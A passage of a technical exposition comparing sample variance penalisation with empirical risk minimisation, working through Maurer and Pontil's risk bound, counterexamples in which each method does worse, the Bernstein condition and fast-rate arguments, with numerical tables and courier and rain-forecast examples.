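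Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, uses "criterion collapse" for cases in which optimising one criterion automatically optimises another. Under the 0–1 loss, the error rate determines the distribution of the loss. Holland shows that every minimiser of the error rate is then also a solution for many criteria that emphasise high losses, such as the average of the worst few per cent of losses. For a generalised form of the variance, the solutions are either the minimisers or the maximisers of the error rate.

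The robust objective, on which the convex version of SVP rests, behaves similarly. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that under the 0–1 loss it ranks classifiers in the same order as the error rate, except where the worst-case error is already 1. They conclude that tuning by the robust objective with the 0–1 loss selects the settings that minimise the ordinary error rate. The same holds for SVP, so computing a variance penalty on validation errors has no benefit.

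Apart from the anomaly at high error rates, SVP can therefore differ from ERM only for losses that take more than two values. The two can still differ in classification, because classifiers are usually trained on a surrogate for the 0–1 loss, which is smoother and also depends on how confident the classifier is. The logistic loss, for example, is close to zero for a confident correct answer and grows without limit as the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong one.

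A rule with a lower SVP objective on the surrogate loss can make more errors. Holland constructs a problem with two scoring rules in which criteria that emphasise the worst losses select the rule with more errors. The table shows SVP applied to one version of this problem, with 70 typical examples and 30 outliers. Rule 1 is right on the typical examples and confidently wrong on the outliers. Rule 2 gives the opposite answers.

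| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 30% | 70% |
| Logistic loss, typical examples | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Logistic loss, outliers | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| Average loss | 1.294 | 1.494 |
| Standard deviation of the loss | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| SVP objective, λ = 2.5 | 1.742 | 1.737 |

ERM chooses rule 1 and SVP narrowly chooses rule 2, which is wrong more than twice as often. The penalty works as designed, since rule 2's logistic losses vary less. But the class of rules is very limited, and a richer one would probably contain a rule that handles both kinds of example.

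Hu and colleagues study the robust objective when the class contains every possible function and the true distribution is known, assumptions they acknowledge are strong. They prove that minimising this objective with a common surrogate loss then yields the same decisions as minimising the ordinary risk, at least on the inputs to which the worst-case reweighting gives any weight. Their result suggests that the choice between the two criteria matters most when the class is limited or the sample is small.

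### A dominated predictor

Suppose predictor A always has a loss of 0.5, and predictor B has a loss of 0 or 0.5 with equal chance. B is never worse than A and is better on half of the examples. B's average loss and standard deviation are both 0.25, so its objective is 0.25(1 + λ/√n), while A's is 0.5. SVP selects A once λ/√n exceeds about 1.

At λ = 2.5 this happens only with a sample of about six, which few people would use. It happens with up to about 16 examples at λ = 4.07, the value from the bound for a hundred predictors, and with up to about 178 at λ = 13.4, the value from the covering-number bound.

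If the improvement is rarer, SVP can reject it in samples of any size. Let B be exactly right on k of the n training examples and have a loss of 0.5 on the others. Putting the average and the standard deviation into the objective shows that SVP prefers A if

k < λ²n / (n − 1 + λ²),

which is close to λ² for large n. At λ = 2.5, SVP rejects B if it is better on up to five examples out of 100, or up to six out of 1,000 or a million. ERM accepts B after a single improvement.

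Maurer and Pontil note that SVP will be inferior to ERM if the better predictors have losses with larger variances, which they call "a somewhat unnatural situation". It is unusual for a whole class to be like that, but a single improvement to a rule can easily make its losses more variable. Suppose the courier company has a rule that is always half an hour out, and an improved version that differs only in being exactly right for the few parcels that go to a collection point. The improved version has the more variable losses. SVP computes a penalty for each rule separately, so it does not use the fact that one is at least as good as the other on every delivery.

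Researchers in finance have long known about this defect, because Harry Markowitz's theory of portfolio choice also trades an average against a variance. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025) states that mean-variance efficiency "does not always prefer more to less", and gives an example in which an investor can improve the ratio of a portfolio's average return to its standard deviation by giving away money in the best outcome. The paper fixes this by letting the investor set aside a non-negative amount in each outcome and judging the portfolio by the best mean-variance score of what remains, so that extra money can never lower the score.

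The repaired score can also be defined as the worst case over reweightings of the outcomes, where the weights must be non-negative, as in the convex version of SVP. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) shows that this criterion can still give the same score to a portfolio and a better one, because extra money in outcomes with zero weight does not raise the score. Similarly, when a predictor improves on examples whose losses are already so low that their weight is zero, the improvement no longer counts against it but does not help its score either.

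### Penalties that resemble SVP

SVP uses the variance of one fixed predictor's losses across examples, which is different from the variance in the bias-variance trade-off. The bias-variance decomposition splits the expected squared error at a given input into the squared bias, the variance of the prediction and unavoidable noise. In lecture slides from the University of Toronto, the prediction is random because it depends on the choice of training set. *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications* extends the decomposition to the 0–1 loss and also averages over training sets of a given size.

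A rule that always predicts a delivery time of three hours has zero variance in the bias-variance sense, because it ignores the training data. Its losses can still vary a great deal, since some parcels arrive after one hour and others after six, and SVP would penalise it for that. The two kinds of variance are related, because the quantity Vₙ/n in the SVP penalty estimates how much the predictor's empirical risk would vary between training sets. Duchi and Namkoong use the terms loosely in this sense, treating the empirical risk as the bias and the penalty term as the variance.

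Weight decay, the most common penalty in machine learning, adds a multiple of the sum of squared parameters to the empirical risk. Hu and colleagues write the general form of such penalties as a term Ω(θ) that depends only on the parameters θ. Maurer and Pontil describe the SVP penalty as a data-dependent regulariser, since it depends on the parameters only through the losses. In many neural networks, multiplying the weights of one layer by ten and dividing those of the next by ten leaves every prediction unchanged. This changes the weight-decay penalty but not the SVP penalty. The two penalties can be used together.

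A fixed preference for low variance looks the most like SVP. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, describe a criterion that adds the standard deviation of the loss to its mean, and trace it to Markowitz, who used the variance instead. Someone with this preference accepts a higher average loss in return for lower variance. They minimise the mean plus γ times the standard deviation, where γ does not depend on n. If the figures for predictors A and B in the first table are their true values, a person with γ = 0.25 should choose A even with unlimited data. SVP with λ = 2.5 also chooses A at n = 100, but switches to B after about 7,700 examples.

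*The Statistical Compass* (2026) states the general principle for penalised estimators. If the weight of the penalty tends to zero and the penalty stays under control, the estimator can converge to the unpenalised optimum. If the weight tends to a positive number, the estimator converges to the optimum of the penalised criterion. SVP with fixed λ is an example of the first case, because its weight λ/√n tends to zero. It therefore has the same target as ERM, the lowest risk, and uses the variance only to judge how far to trust the average. If λ is tuned separately at each sample size, λ/√n need not tend to zero, so SVP may no longer fall clearly into the first case.

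*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) is a recent example of a fixed preference. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The method penalises the variance of the total reward with coefficient β. In a small simulated grid world, a coefficient of 0.1 reduced this variance from about 3,000 to about 500 and left the average reward about the same. At 0.3 the variance fell further, but the average reward also fell slightly because the program became too cautious about one region of the grid. Since low variance is itself a goal here, more data would not be a reason to reduce β.

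Other methods penalise differences between groups of examples. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), Krueger and colleagues assume that the training data come from several environments, such as different hospitals, and that conditions may change further after deployment. They add a multiple of the variance of the environments' average losses to the training objective. In *Risk Variance Penalization* (2020), Xie, Ye and colleagues replace this variance with the standard deviation. Holland and Tanabe use a similar formula for fairness, with demographic groups in place of environments.

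These penalties do not measure variation within a group. Suppose two predictors are compared on two equally large groups. The first has losses of 0 or 0.8 with equal probability in both groups. The second always has a loss of 0.3 in one group and 0.5 in the other. Both have an average loss of 0.4. The group penalty is zero for the first predictor and positive for the second, so it favours the first. The standard deviation over all examples is 0.4 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so SVP favours the second.

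The algebra is nevertheless almost identical. Xie and colleagues show that their penalised objective equals the largest weighted average of the environments' losses, where the weights sum to one, may be negative and lie within a given chi-square distance of equal weights. Replacing environments with examples gives the SVP weights derived above. Negative weights are an unwelcome side effect in SVP, but Krueger and colleagues consider them useful. A model may do well in one environment by relying on a cue that fails elsewhere, and a negative weight on that environment discourages the model from using the cue.

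Their example uses images of coloured digits. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training data, but its correlation with the label reverses in the test data. As the penalty grows, the model learns to ignore colour. Its loss rises in the environments where colour helped most, and its performance becomes more even across environments. Krueger and colleagues also note that the penalty does not separate poor fit from noise in the data, so it can force equally bad predictions everywhere when some environments are noisier than others.

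## The guarantee, and when it beats empirical risk minimisation

Maurer and Pontil justify SVP with Theorem 15, which bounds the risk of the predictor that SVP selects in terms of the variance of the best predictor's loss.

### The bound and its proof

Write f̂ for the predictor that SVP selects, and let f* be any predictor in the class, fixed without looking at the sample. Let N be the covering number from the uniform bound for infinite classes, and set L = ln(30N/δ) and λ = √(18L). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

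R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ √( 32 V(f*) L / n ) + 22L / (n − 1).

If f* is the best predictor in the class, the left-hand side is SVP's excess risk. If the loss of f* also has zero variance, the first term vanishes and the excess risk shrinks at the fast rate, L/n.

The proof combines three inequalities, each of which fails with probability at most δ/3. The first is the uniform bound, applied to f̂:

R(f̂) ≤ Rₙ(f̂) + λ√( Vₙ(f̂)/n ) + 15L/(n − 1).

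The first two terms on the right are the SVP objective. Since f̂ minimises that objective, putting f* in its place can only make the right-hand side larger. This step removes f̂, and with it any dependence on how much the losses of the selected predictor vary. What remains is to relate the sample average and sample variance of f* to their true values. Since f* does not depend on the sample, inequalities for a single predictor are enough. Bennett's inequality gives

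Rₙ(f*) ≤ R(f*) + √( 2V(f*) ln(3/δ) / n ) + ln(3/δ)/(3n),

and the bound on the standard deviation gives

√Vₙ(f*) ≤ √V(f*) + √( 2 ln(3/δ) / (n − 1) ).

Because ln(3/δ) is smaller than L, the two terms that contain the standard deviation of f* add up to at most (√2 + √18)√(V(f*)L/n) = √(32V(f*)L/n). The terms of order 1/n have coefficients 15, 1/3 and 6, which add up to 21⅓, and Maurer and Pontil round this up to 22.

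For a finite class of M predictors, the same argument with the finite-class bound gives L = ln(6M/δ), λ = √(2L) and

R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ √( 8V(f*) L / n ) + 14L / (3(n − 1)).

The table gives this guarantee for 100 predictors and δ = 0.05, where λ is 4.33. The last row is the guarantee for ERM that follows from Hoeffding's inequality.

| Best predictor's standard deviation | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
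|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.044 | 0.0044 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.013 | 0.0032 |
| 0.5 | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.014 |
| ERM, any standard deviation | 0.129 | 0.041 | 0.013 |

With 1,000 examples, SVP has the better guarantee if the best predictor's standard deviation is below about 0.31. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the largest possible value, ERM has the better guarantee at every sample size in the table.

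Maurer and Pontil state these finite-class constants for sample compression, which replaces a complicated class with a finite one. The analyst trains an algorithm on every subset of d examples, tests each resulting predictor on the other n − d examples and applies SVP to the test results. With n = 1,000 and d = 5, there are about 8 trillion subsets. This number enters the bound only through its logarithm, so the last term is still just 0.16.

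### What the guarantee needs

The theorem requires independent examples, bounded losses and a class of limited complexity, but the class need not be convex and the loss needs no special shape. It gives a fast rate if some predictor with near-minimal risk also has a small loss variance, however much the other predictors' losses vary.

The bound holds for any f*, including predictors that don't have the lowest risk. Suppose the best of 100 predictors has a risk of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.40, and another has a risk of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.02. With 1,000 examples, the bound guarantees that SVP's risk is at most 0.45 if f* is the best predictor, and at most 0.36 if f* is the other one.

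The table slightly understates ERM's guarantee, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for the risk of the best predictor. Duchi and Namkoong explain that ERM often has a guarantee whose main term is proportional to √(R(f*)/n). For losses between 0 and 1, the variance is never larger than the risk, so SVP's guarantee improves on this most when the variance is much smaller than the risk. The couriers' rule A has a risk of 0.40 and a variance of 0.0036, so the main term for SVP would be about ten times smaller, ignoring constants. If the best risk is close to zero, ERM does about as well. Maurer and Pontil similarly conclude that SVP may be a good alternative when the best predictors still have substantial risk and some of them have very small variance.

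The guarantee can be poor for very large classes, partly because its covering number uses the very fine scale of 1/n. For classes of VC dimension d (the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way), *Orthogonal Statistical Learning* (2019) shows that this scale adds an unnecessary factor of √(ln n), and proves a bound of order √(V(f*)d/n) for a related penalty.

Xu and Zeevi (2020), in *Towards Optimal Problem Dependent Generalization Error Bounds in Statistical Learning Theory*, find a larger loss in classes that no fixed number of parameters can describe. For some of these, the best earlier variance-based guarantees shrink only like n^(−1/3) when the variance stays fixed, which is slower than 1/√n. Their method's guarantee restores the 1/√n dependence and still improves as the variance falls. The method uses half of the data to estimate the lowest risk in the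 class. On the other half, it penalises each predictor by the average squared distance of its losses from that estimate, rather than from the predictor's own average.

No choice of penalty can give the fast rate on every problem. Rigollet and Tsybakov (2011) prove this in *Sparse Estimation by Exponential Weighting* for regression with squared error and normally distributed noise. In that setting, any method that selects a single predictor from a list of M, as SVP does, has an excess risk of order √(ln M / n) on some problem, with or without a penalty. A weighted average of all the predictors, with weights that fall exponentially as the empirical risk rises, achieves ln M / n.

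### A constant loss against a coin flip

To show that SVP can beat ERM, Maurer and Pontil use a class of two predictors. One always has a loss of 1/2. The other has a loss of 0 or 1, with mean 1/2 + ε. The constant predictor is better by ε and has zero variance, so this is the clearest case of the theorem's premise.

With n = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and λ = 2.5, ERM selects the coin flip if its average loss falls below 0.5, which happens in about 25% of samples. The two averages tie in another 2%. SVP's penalty adds about 0.04 to the coin flip's average loss, so SVP selects it only if that average is 0.460 or lower, which happens in about 0.1% of samples.

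The standard error of the coin flip's average loss is about 0.016, so its expected loss of 0.51 is 0.63 standard errors above the constant predictor's loss. ERM wrongly picks the coin flip if chance lowers that average by more than 0.63 standard errors, while SVP does so only if chance lowers it by more than 0.63 + λ = 3.13 standard errors.

The theorem is much more conservative than this calculation. For two predictors and δ = 0.05, it requires λ = 3.31 and guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.026 with 1,000 examples. Since the worse predictor's excess risk is only 0.01, the guarantee does not rule it out until the sample reaches about 2,560. But with this λ and 1,000 examples, SVP has about a 0.004% chance of selecting the worse predictor.

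Adding more coin flips makes the difference larger, as Maurer and Pontil note. Suppose the class contains the constant predictor and a hundred independent coin flips, each with a mean of 0.51. With 1,000 examples, at least one of the flips will almost certainly have an average below 0.5, so ERM almost always chooses wrongly. SVP with λ = 2.5 chooses wrongly about 8% of the time. With λ = 4.33, the value from the theorem for a hundred predictors, it does so less than 0.01% of the time.

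### The slow rate of ERM in this example

Maurer and Pontil use the example to prove that ERM's excess risk can't shrink faster than 1/√n in general. They apply Slud's inequality, which gives a lower limit on the tail of a binomial distribution. For ε ≤ 1/√8 and n ≥ 1/ε², it implies that ERM selects the coin flip with probability at least exp(−8nε²). Calling this probability δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least δ, the excess risk of ERM is at least

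ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (8n) ).

The condition n ≥ 1/ε² means that δ is at most exp(−8), or 0.03%, so the formal result concerns rare failures. A normal approximation shows that ERM also fails often. When ε is 0.375/√n, the worst value for ERM, it selects the coin flip about 23% of the time at any large sample size, and its average excess risk is 0.085/√n.

*A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) shows that ERM can reach the fast rate when the variance of the excess loss is at most a constant times the excess risk. Here that variance stays close to 1/4 while the excess risk shrinks with ε, so no constant works for all ε.

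With λ fixed at 2.5, SVP's worst-case average excess risk falls only as 1/√n, like ERM's, because for some ε of order 1/√n SVP has a small chance of error that stays constant as n grows. This worst-case average is 0.0004/√n, about 220 times smaller than ERM's. The theorem guarantees the 1/n rate only outside an event of probability δ. For the average excess risk to fall nearly that fast, λ has to grow slowly with the sample size, roughly like √(ln n).

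The lower bound for ERM also depends on letting ε shrink as n grows. If ε stays fixed, ERM's chance of choosing wrongly falls towards zero, as with the couriers' rules A and B, and Hoeffding's inequality limits it to exp(−2nε²). For ε = 0.01, if ties are split evenly, the actual chance is 26% with 1,000 examples, 2.3% with 10,000 and about one in eight billion with 100,000.

Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, show that in binary classification ERM's excess risk falls exponentially on every fixed problem only if the class is finite. For infinite classes with a finite VC dimension, the excess risk always falls faster than 1/√n, but no specific faster rate holds for every problem. The 1/√n rate still matters when the number of examples is fixed, because a large class may well contain predictors about 1/√n worse than the best.

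### The example reversed

If the coin flip instead has a mean loss of 0.50 and the constant predictor a loss of 0.51, the gap is the same, but the better predictor is now the noisy one. With 1,000 examples and λ = 2.5, SVP selects the worse predictor about 97% of the time, while ERM still does so about 26% of the time.

The penalty again adds about 0.04 to the coin flip's average, so SVP selects it only if that average is 0.470 or lower, about 1.9 standard errors below its mean. The table shows how the chance of selecting the worse predictor changes with the sample size.

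| n | ERM, either version | SVP, constant predictor better | SVP, coin flip better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 0.1% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 2.3% | below 0.001% | 70% |
| 100,000 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | 0.007% |

SVP starts to favour the better predictor at about 15,600 examples, where the penalty equals the gap of 0.01.

Switching from ERM to SVP can also raise the average excess risk by more than it can lower it. When the constant predictor is better, the switch lowers it by at most 0.085/√n, because ERM's average excess risk is never larger than that. When the coin flip is better, the switch can raise it by up to 0.67/√n, about eight times as much. With 1,000 examples, the largest increase occurs when the two predictors' risks differ by about 0.03, where SVP selects the worse predictor 69% of the time and ERM 2.3% of the time.

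Someone who doesn't know which predictor is noisier for a good reason should therefore prefer ERM in this two-predictor problem. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for using a fixed set of past trials to choose among options with unknown average rewards. Some averages are less reliable there because those options have been tried less often, not because their rewards vary more. For a pair of mirror-image problems with two options each, the paper shows that choosing the option with the highest observed average minimises the larger of the two expected losses.

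### Is the reversed case unnatural?

Maurer and Pontil consider cases like the reversed example somewhat unnatural. They expect good predictors to have steady losses when the noise in a problem comes from many independent sources, none of which matters much, because the loss then stays close to its mean. This is plausible when the loss on one example is an average over many parts, such as the pixels of an image.

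It is less plausible when each example has a single uncertain outcome. Suppose it rains on 60% of days, independently from day to day, and two forecasters each state a probability of rain. The loss is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. One forecaster always says 50% and has a loss of 0.25 every day. The other always says 60% and has a loss of 0.16 on wet days and 0.36 on dry ones. The second forecaster's mean loss is lower, at 0.24, but its standard deviation is 0.098 rather than 0.

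After 100 days, ERM selects the forecaster who always says 50% about 15% of the time, while SVP with λ = 2.5 does so about 91% of the time. SVP favours the better forecaster only after about 600 days. The case is realistic because a forecast of 50% gives the same loss whatever happens, so any more informative forecast of an uncertain event has more variable losses. Another ordinary case of the same problem is SVP's rejection of rare improvements, such as the collection-point rule for the couriers.

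Maurer and Pontil's view is more convincing for a large class. Xiao and colleagues compare choosing the option with the best average, the best pessimistic estimate (the average reward minus a margin for uncertainty) or the best optimistic one. In theory, all three have the same worst case up to logarithmic factors. Any method that does well on some problems does arbitrarily worse on others than a method suited to them. In the paper's simulations with two options, pessimism and optimism each did best on half of the problems.

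As the number of options grew, the share of problems on which pessimism was best quickly approached 100%. In these simulations, a randomly chosen half or quarter of the options had many past trials and the others very few. Pessimism does well if at least one good option is well tested, which becomes more likely with more options. Optimism does better only if nearly all the good options are poorly tested. By analogy, SVP needs only one good predictor with steady losses, and a class of hundreds will probably contain one if variance is unrelated to risk.

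That condition matters more than the size of the class. Xiao and colleagues drew the well-tested options without regard to how good they were. Among probability forecasts like those above, lower variance goes with higher risk, so adding more cautious forecasters to the class would not help SVP.

Both kinds of example are therefore possible, and theory alone can't establish which is more common. Maurer and Pontil call their two-predictor case a "very artificial construction". Duchi and Namkoong give a different example, in which their convex version of SVP has the fast rate and ERM the slow one, and they call it "somewhat contrived".

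### A simulation with 500 predictors

Maurer and Pontil also compared the two methods on randomly generated problems with 500 predictors each. They drew each predictor's risk a uniformly between 1/4 and 3/4 and, independently, the standard deviation b of its loss uniformly between 0 and 1/4. The predictor's loss on each example was a − b or a + b with equal probability. They used λ = 2.5 and sample sizes from 10 to 500, and averaged the true risk of the predictor each method chose over 10,000 problems.

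SVP had consistently lower excess risk than ERM, but Maurer and Pontil point out that the advantage was small compared with the best predictor's risk of about 1/4. ERM's total risk was therefore only slightly higher.

The design favours SVP. Risk and standard deviation are independent, so a class of 500 nearly always contains a predictor with both near-minimal risk and low standard deviation, which the theorem requires. On average, ten predictors have a risk within 0.01 of the lowest possible value, and two of those ten have a standard deviation below 0.05.

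The other advantage comes from the range of the risks. No predictor can have a risk below 1/4, so an average loss below 1/4 must be partly luck, and luck can lower a noisy predictor's average loss by more. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves for a related decision problem that, when performance is averaged over randomly drawn problems, the best method is to choose the option with the best expected value given the data and the way the problems were drawn. This method outperforms pessimism by that measure.

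In Maurer and Pontil's simulation, this ideal method would correct each predictor's average loss for the lower limit of 1/4 on expected risk. If the averages are roughly normal and the standard errors known, it would add 0.8 standard errors to an average of exactly 1/4, 1.5 to an average one standard error below 1/4, and 2.4 to an average two standard errors below. ERM makes no correction, whereas SVP adds 2.5 standard errors to every average, which is close to the ideal for the luckiest predictors, the ones most likely to mislead ERM. The ideal correction is almost zero for an average well above 1/4, so the same penalty could do harm on problems without such a limit.

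The simulated losses also had a simple structure that real losses rarely have. Each predictor had only two possible losses, so an analyst who knew this could find its exact risk by taking the midpoint once both had appeared. Maurer and Pontil did not test the methods on real data, and they list such a comparison among the open questions at the end of their paper.

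## Variance of the loss and variance of the excess loss

SVP's guarantee depends on how much the best predictor's loss varies across examples. ERM also reaches the fast rate on many problems, including some where every predictor has a noisy loss. Its fast rates depend on the variance of the excess loss, which is a predictor's loss minus the best predictor's loss on the same example.

Suppose that storms affect half of the courier company's deliveries. One rule has a loss of 0.10 in good weather and 0.70 in a storm. A second rule has losses of 0.12 and 0.72. The better rule's loss has a standard deviation of 0.30, but the second rule's excess loss is 0.02 on every delivery, so it has no variance. ERM therefore picks the better rule from any sample, even a single delivery.

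SVP also picks the better rule, because the two rules have the same sample variance. But its guarantee is much weaker, allowing an excess risk of up to 0.088 for two predictors, 1,000 deliveries and δ = 0.05. The guarantee depends on the variance caused by the weather, even though the weather affects both rules equally and does not obscure which is better.

### The Bernstein condition

Write ℓ_f for the loss of predictor f and f* for the best predictor in the class. The class satisfies the Bernstein condition if there is a constant c such that, for every f in it,

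Var(ℓ_f − ℓ_f*) ≤ c · (R(f) − R(f*)).

Under the Bernstein condition, a predictor whose risk is close to the best predictor's must also have losses close to the best predictor's on most examples, apart from a constant shift. Van Erven and colleagues credit the name to Bartlett and Mendelson (2006), who bounded the second moment of the excess loss rather than its variance. The two versions give the same rates. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the condition does not restrict the loss itself, whose variance can remain positive at the best predictor.

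For a finite class, the fast rate follows in a few steps. ERM can select f only if f's average excess loss on the sample is zero or negative. Let Δ be the excess risk of f, which is the mean of its excess loss, and V the variance. For losses between 0 and 1, Bernstein's inequality limits the probability of such an average to

exp( −nΔ² / (2V + 4Δ/3) ).

Under the Bernstein condition V is at most cΔ, so one factor of Δ cancels and the limit becomes exp(−nΔ/(2c + 4/3)). A union bound over M predictors then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk of ERM is at most

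(2c + 4/3) · ln(M/δ) / n.

With c = 1, 100 predictors, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 examples, this bound on the excess risk is 0.025, compared with 0.129 from Hoeffding's inequality. Guaranteeing an excess risk of at most 0.01 takes about 2,500 examples with this bound and 166,000 with Hoeffding's.

A weaker condition raises the excess risk on the right-hand side to a power β between 0 and 1. The same argument then gives a rate of n^(−1/(2−β)), which is 1/n for β = 1 and n^(−2/3) for β = 1/2. For β = 0, the condition holds for every bounded loss but gives only the slow rate, n^(−1/2). *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality* (2019) states the general rate n^(−1/(2−β)), up to logarithmic factors, for ERM over classes with a fixed number of parameters.

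Infinite classes need an extra argument, which *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* organises into three steps. First, the excess risk Δ of ERM's choice is at most the gap between the expected and the average excess loss of that choice. Second, for a class with d parameters, this gap is of order √(Vd/n), ignoring logarithms. Third, since V is at most cΔ, Δ ≤ √(cΔd/n), which gives Δ ≤ cd/n. The same bound can be reached by repeatedly updating the bounds on V and Δ. With c = 1 and d/n = 0.0001, the crude bound V ≤ 1 gives Δ ≤ 0.01. This lowers the bound on V to 0.01, which lowers the bound on Δ to 0.001, then 0.0003, and so on towards 0.0001.

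The condition fails when two predictors tie for the lowest risk but have different losses, because their excess risk is zero while the variance of the difference between their losses is positive. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, allow for ties by comparing each predictor with a suitable member of the set of best predictors.

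### Three sources of the condition

The condition is easiest to satisfy when some predictor has zero risk. That predictor's loss is always zero, so every other predictor's excess loss equals its loss. Since the loss lies between 0 and 1, it is at least as large as its square, so the condition holds with c = 1.

In classification, the condition can hold because the labels are not too noisy. Under the 0–1 loss, the excess loss of f is nonzero only where f and f* disagree, so its variance is at most the probability of disagreement. Suppose that f* always predicts the more likely label and that this label is correct at least 90% of the time for every input. Where f disagrees with f*, f is wrong at least 90% of the time and f* at most 10%, so the expected excess loss is at least 0.8 times the probability of disagreement. The condition then holds with c = 1/0.8 = 1.25. If the more likely label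 were correct only 51% of the time, c would be 50.

Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov introduced a weaker version that allows the labels to have nearly even odds on a small share of the inputs. It yields rates between the slow and the fast one. Xu and Zeevi note that the Bernstein condition covers both this version and the strict one.

With 10% label noise, the best classifier's loss has a variance of 0.09, so the guarantee for SVP has a term of order 1/√n. But under the 0–1 loss, SVP and ERM select the same classifiers, apart from the anomaly at high error rates. SVP, like ERM, therefore converges faster than 1/√n on such problems, although its guarantee does not show this.

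The last common source is curvature, meaning that the risk rises at least quadratically with distance from the best predictor. If the excess risk is at least κ times the squared distance from f*, and the second moment of the excess loss is at most K times that squared distance, then the condition holds with c = K/κ.

The rain forecasts from the previous section, with their squared loss, are an example. If it rains with probability p and the forecast is always q, the excess risk is (q − p)² and the variance of the excess loss is 4p(1 − p)(q − p)². For every q, the variance is 4p(1 − p) times the excess risk, and this factor is at most 1.

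This calculation assumes that the class contains every q. If it contains only the forecasts 50% and 60% and the true probability is 55.1%, then 60% is better by 0.0002, while the variance of the excess loss is 0.0099. The variance is about 50 times the difference, and this ratio grows without limit as p approaches 55%. The loss is as curved as before, but the class lacks the forecasts between 50% and 60%, where the best one lies. *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian-Rademacher-Shtarkov-MDL Complexity* (2017) therefore assumes a convex class, one that contains every average of its members, and an exp-concave loss, such as the squared loss on a bounded range. The condition then holds with β = 1, and ERM reaches the best possible rates for certain very rich classes.

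When the loss is unbounded, curvature is also not enough to bound the variance of the excess loss in terms of the excess risk. *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016) gives a regression problem with squared loss and a sequence of predictors whose excess risk stays bounded while the variance of their excess loss grows without limit.

### One problem for each method

In Maurer and Pontil's two-predictor example, where the constant-loss predictor's risk is ε lower than the coin flip's, the ratio of the excess-loss variance to the excess risk is about 1/(4ε). This is 25 for ε = 0.01 and 250 for ε = 0.001, so no single c bounds the ratio for every ε. With c = 1/(4ε), the bound for ERM requires about ln(M/δ)/(2ε²) examples to rule out the coin flip, which is the slow rate, while SVP's guarantee gives the fast rate.

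The rain forecast is the opposite case. If it rains on 60% of days, the best forecast's loss has a standard deviation of 0.098, so SVP's guarantee shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. ERM forecasts the observed frequency of rain, and its average excess risk is exactly 0.24/n.

SVP performs better than its guarantee. The standard deviation of the loss is proportional to |1 − 2q|, so it is smallest when the forecast q is 50%. SVP therefore moves the observed frequency towards 50% by λ standard errors, stopping at 50% if it gets there. After 1,000 days with λ = 2.5, SVP forecasts about 56% instead of 60%, and its average excess risk is 0.0017, against 0.00024 for ERM. In large samples SVP's excess risk is 1 + λ² times ERM's, or about seven times for λ = 2.5, but both shrink like 1/n. Curvature limits the harm because a forecast's excess risk is the square of its error, which is tiny when the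 error is small.

The forecast is a special case of least squares, which is ERM with the squared loss. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that least squares is essentially optimal when the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus normally distributed noise. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* considers linear prediction when only s of p coefficients are nonzero. Under standard conditions on the inputs, it bounds the excess risk of ERM with a limit on the total size of the coefficients by a term of order σ² s ln(p/δ)/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise. More noise raises this bound, but the bound still shrinks at the fast rate of 1/n.

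The table shows that the two variances can be large or small in any combination.

| Problem | Variance of the best predictor's loss | Excess-loss variance divided by excess risk | SVP guarantee | ERM guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some predictor has zero risk | 0 | at most 1 | fast | fast |
| Constant loss, better than a coin flip by 0.01 | 0 | 25 | fast | slow |
| Any fixed forecast, rain on 60% of days | 0.0096 | 0.96 | slow | fast |
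| Coin flip, better than a constant loss by 0.01 | 0.25 | 25 | slow | slow |

For the two coin-flip problems, "slow" describes what happens as the gap of 0.01 shrinks with the sample size.

### Least absolute deviations

Duchi and Namkoong compare the guarantees on a regression problem with absolute error as the loss. The outcome is a linear function of the inputs with d parameters, plus independent uniform noise between −b and b. Let S be an upper bound on the difference between the predictions of any two parameter settings. This bound grows with the size of the parameter space and of the inputs. The loss is at most S + b. The best predictor has a risk of b/2 and a loss variance of b²/12.

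Their bound on the excess risk for the convex version of SVP is, up to a constant factor,

√( d b² ln n / n ) + d(S + b) ln n / n.

For ERM, they start from a standard bound in which the largest possible loss times the best risk takes the place of the variance. With the usual dependence on d, it becomes

√( d b(S + b) ln n / n ) + d(S + b) ln n / n.

The main term of the penalised bound depends only on the noise, while ERM's also depends on the size of the parameter space. If S is 99 times b, ERM's main term is ten times the penalised bound's. However, S also appears in the last term of both bounds, and in this example that term is the larger part of the penalised bound until n/ln n reaches about 10,000d. At that point ERM's bound is 5.5 times the penalised one, ignoring constants, and the ratio approaches ten only in much larger samples.

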